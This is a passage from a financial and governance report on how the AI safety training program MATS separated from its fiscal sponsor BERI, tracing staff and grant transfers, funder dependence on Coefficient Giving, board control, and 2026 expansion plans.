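MATS may have become independent because of its size. It accounted for more than half of BERI's spending in 2023, and BERI had little unrestricted money to cover the program's bills. MATS already had its own directors and a budget of several million dollars, so it needed a host less than a new program would. It may also have planned to leave from the start. The City of Chicago advises sponsored projects that sponsorship can be either a first step toward independence or a long-term arrangement, and that both have advantages.

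Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the program survived partly because it had a human resources department and a policy on participants' welfare, which he said some similar projects resisted. This suggests he was willing to take on the administration that an independent charity needs, but he was not explaining why MATS left BERI.

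### What leaving a sponsor involves

The leaders of a Model A project must first create an organization to take it over. They incorporate it, choose a board and adopt bylaws, then apply to the IRS for tax exemption. SPARC (2025), which campaigns for open access to research, expected the IRS to take six to eight months when it left its sponsor, the New Venture Fund. SPARC planned to operate as a nonprofit in the meantime.

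The staff then move from the sponsor's payroll to the new employer's. SPARC hired an outside firm to handle payroll, benefits and compliance, and found its own accountants and lawyers. Contracts can be harder to move because the sponsor signed them, so the new charity needs the landlord's or supplier's consent to take one over, or must negotiate a new one. Sometimes it is easier for the sponsor to keep paying until a contract ends.

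Finally, the sponsor transfers the project's unspent restricted funds. The donors' restrictions still apply, and some grant agreements require the donor to approve the transfer.

| Step | Evidence for MATS |
|---|---|
| New company | Confirmed by its founding documents and 2023 tax notice |
| Board | Confirmed by its bylaws and a list of three board members |
| Tax exemption | Confirmed, but the date is uncertain |
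| Transfer of staff | Probable, from changes in BERI's payroll |
| Transfer of contracts | No direct evidence |
| Transfer of restricted funds | Payments confirmed, but not which grants they came from |

BERI's 2024 return, republished by Siviq, no longer lists Kidd and his co-director, Christian Smith, among the employees who earned more than $100,000. At their 2023 salaries, both would have earned that much by late September, so they had probably left BERI's payroll by then.

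Other MATS staff probably moved as well. BERI's spending on salaries and benefits fell by 28 percent in 2024, to $1,513,517. Its reported number of employees rose from 30 to 36, but that count includes everyone who worked for BERI at any time that year, including those who left.

BERI also kept paying for the program after the date MATS gives for the end of the sponsorship. It reported $3,219,325 in MATS spending for 2024, of which $1,633,000 was grants. The other $1,586,325 was for costs that BERI paid directly. Some of this may have been for housing or office space that it had paid for in advance. But even if all of BERI's prepaid expenses at the end of 2023 were for MATS, more than $1.1 million would have been new costs.

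The most likely explanation is that BERI had already signed contracts for the cohort that began work in Berkeley on January 8, 2024, and honored them. MATS's phrase "prior to 2024" may refer to the end of the sponsorship agreement, with BERI finishing the practical work over the following months.

### BERI's payments to the new charity

MATS lists five payments from BERI:

| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
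| January 29, 2024 | $1,000 |
| February 2, 2024 | $499,000 |
| May 10, 2024 | $500,000 |
| June 3, 2024 | $500,000 |
| March 5, 2025 | $450,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,950,000** |

The first payment was probably a test of the new charity's bank details, since the second brought the total to exactly $500,000. BERI therefore seems to have sent the 2024 money in three equal installments. MATS Research received its first direct grant money from Open Philanthropy eight days after the last installment, so BERI's payments gave it money to operate with until then.

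BERI reported a larger sum for 2024, $1,521,400. The extra $21,400 could be equipment or another non-cash item, which MATS would not have included in its list of cash donations.

No published document identifies which original grants the payments came from. The most likely source is Open Philanthropy's November 2023 award of $2,641,368 to BERI, which came just before the separation. But BERI spent $3,219,325 on MATS in 2024, including the money it transferred, so that award can't have covered all of the spending.

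BERI must also have received money for MATS that does not appear in the funders' public lists. The awards listed by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund total $7,488,005, and BERI spent $6,941,946 on MATS in 2023 and 2024 alone. That leaves $546,059 for the first two cohorts, less than half of what Open Philanthropy awarded for them. The $450,000 payment in 2025 would use up most of that remainder. Some of the money BERI transferred could therefore have come from donors who have never been publicly linked to MATS.

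Kidd told Haimes that MATS never took any funding from FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, and this is probably true. If so, the grant money that BERI returned in 2023 is unlikely to have come out of MATS's budget, even if FTX's estate received it.

### What the separation did to BERI's finances

BERI's expenses exceeded its revenue by $1,807,190 in 2024, mostly because it was spending money it had recorded as revenue in earlier years. A charity that uses accrual accounting generally records an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor commits it, so a grant committed in late 2023 and spent in 2024 can produce a surplus in the first year and a deficit in the second.

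The money transferred to MATS Research equaled 84 percent of the deficit. BERI's restricted funds fell by $2,001,533, to $3,417,934, while its unrestricted funds rose by $194,343, to $891,498. BERI also owned less equipment than a year earlier. Even if all of its equipment is counted as unrestricted, its other unrestricted assets rose from $138,000 at the end of 2023 to about $506,000. BERI therefore had more money of its own after MATS left, and it was no longer responsible for new commitments by its largest program.

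BERI's spending on its main university program also rose by 65 percent, to $3,732,201. Donations to BERI fell by $1.9 million, but Open Philanthropy had awarded it $3.1 million for MATS the year before, so donations for other purposes probably increased.

### Where MATS's money comes from

According to Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a summary of the charity's tax data, the new charity received $6.3 million in 2024, spent $2.9 million and finished the year with $3.4 million in net assets. Those assets equal the year's surplus to the nearest $100,000, so the charity must have started 2024 with almost nothing, and BERI must still have held nearly all of the program's US money.

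That $3.4 million would have covered about 14 months of spending at the 2024 rate, but much of it was probably committed. Open Philanthropy's 2024 award was for two cohorts, and the second ran over the winter of 2024–25.

MATS's list of cash donations gives these totals:

| Source | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | 65% | $20,011,710 | 96% |
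| BERI | $1,500,000 | 24% | $450,000 | 2% |
| Other donors | $706,365 | 11% | $429,694 | 2% |
| **Total** | **$6,248,394** | **100%** | **$20,891,404** | **100%** |

In the 2024 entries on MATS's page, the name "Silicon Valley Community Foundation" is split across two lines, with a payment of $382,029 between the halves and another of $660,000 after them. This makes it unclear whether both payments came from the foundation. Impala's data suggests that both did, because it lists MATS's largest 2024 grant as more than $4 million, and the foundation's total reaches that level only with the $660,000 included.

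The foundation also holds money for other donors, so Coefficient Giving may not have recommended the $660,000. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share of the 2024 donations would be 54 percent. Both figures contradict an automatically generated statement on Impala's page that no funder provided at least half of MATS's revenue.

The table counts Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as one source because Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's largest funder, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Some of the 2025 money may have come from Coefficient Giving's other funders, but Coefficient Giving still recommended it.

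BERI's payments make MATS look less dependent on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) than it was in 2024, because much of that money had probably come from the same funder. Excluding BERI's payments, Coefficient Giving provided 85 percent of donations to MATS in 2024 and 98 percent in 2025. It had also provided 84 percent of the known awards to BERI for MATS.

The share rose mainly because Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave five times as much as the year before, but also because other donors gave 39 percent less. MATS therefore did not broaden its support in its first two years as a charity. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* summarizes one of the larger awards, two 2025 grants totaling $2,321,550 for research projects by the winter 2024–25 cohort. The earlier awards did not list this cost separately.

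AI companies have given MATS computing credits and access to their products. MATS values Anthropic's 2024 donation at $35,000, Google's 2025 donation at $100,000 and OpenAI's 2026 donation at $120,000. These amounts are small compared with its cash income. MATS also received research grants from Thinking Machines, another AI company, but does not state their value.

### How independent MATS became

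Legal control moved from BERI's board to MATS's own. Impala lists Joshua Jacobson, Michael Aird and Abigail Olvera as the three board members. None of them served on BERI's board in 2023 or 2024. Kidd and Smith are not listed, which suggests that the board can supervise the program's executives without giving them a vote. BERI's executive director, by contrast, had a vote on BERI's board in 2023.

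MATS could now hire staff and sign a lease without a sponsor's approval, but it also became liable for its own debts.

MATS is less independent financially. A donor that provides 96 percent of a charity's income can influence its plans without a seat on the board, because the charity depends on that donor's next grant. MATS now estimates that each additional participant costs $40,800, so all the money from other donors in 2025 would pay for about ten people.

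Haimes asked Kidd whether MATS chose mentors to please its funders. Kidd denied this, but acknowledged that MATS had discussed research topics with Coefficient Giving more in the early days. He said that for at least two and a half years, MATS had made its own selections without consulting the funder. He also said MATS had studied Coefficient Giving's decisions and built a selection committee from the experts the funder had consulted or would have consulted. The funder may not need to intervene, since MATS relies on many of the same people's judgment.

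The interview took place after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, so the period of independent selection that Kidd described probably began around 2023, while BERI was still the sponsor. If so, MATS didn't need to become a charity to choose its mentors independently. MATS also depended on Coefficient Giving before the separation, so that dependence is weak evidence that independence failed. The separation mainly changed who held legal responsibility for the program.

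### MATS in 2026

MATS now has a British subsidiary, MATS Research UK Ltd, based in London. The company is limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. Its only member is the US charity, MATS Research Inc., which can therefore control it directly. The subsidiary's registration number suggests that it dates from 2026, because the UK registry issues numbers roughly in sequence. It appears to be separate from MATS London Ltd, the company named in a 2023 grant.

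The program has grown far beyond its pilot, which Kidd said had five participants. *MATS Research*, the charity's fundraising page on Every.org, describes a 12-week program with cohorts in Berkeley and London. An undated MATS page says a recent cohort had 90 participants and more than 40 mentors. In a later appeal for MATS's 2026 programs, Kidd wrote that it supported 100 participants twice a year.

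MATS planned to expand its summer and winter cohorts to 120 people each and add a third cohort in the fall of 2026. *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, a forum thread where Hixson and Kidd each answered for a different charity, gives an estimate of $40,800 per place. At that price, the 40 extra places in the summer and winter cohorts would cost about $1.6 million a year. Kidd also wanted to start a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. It is unclear how much of this plan MATS has carried out.

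The newest tax returns available for both charities appear to be from 2024. BERI lists annual reports and audited accounts only up to 2023. MATS's donation list extends into 2026, but its only entry for that year is OpenAI's non-cash gift, so it does not show who paid for the expansion.
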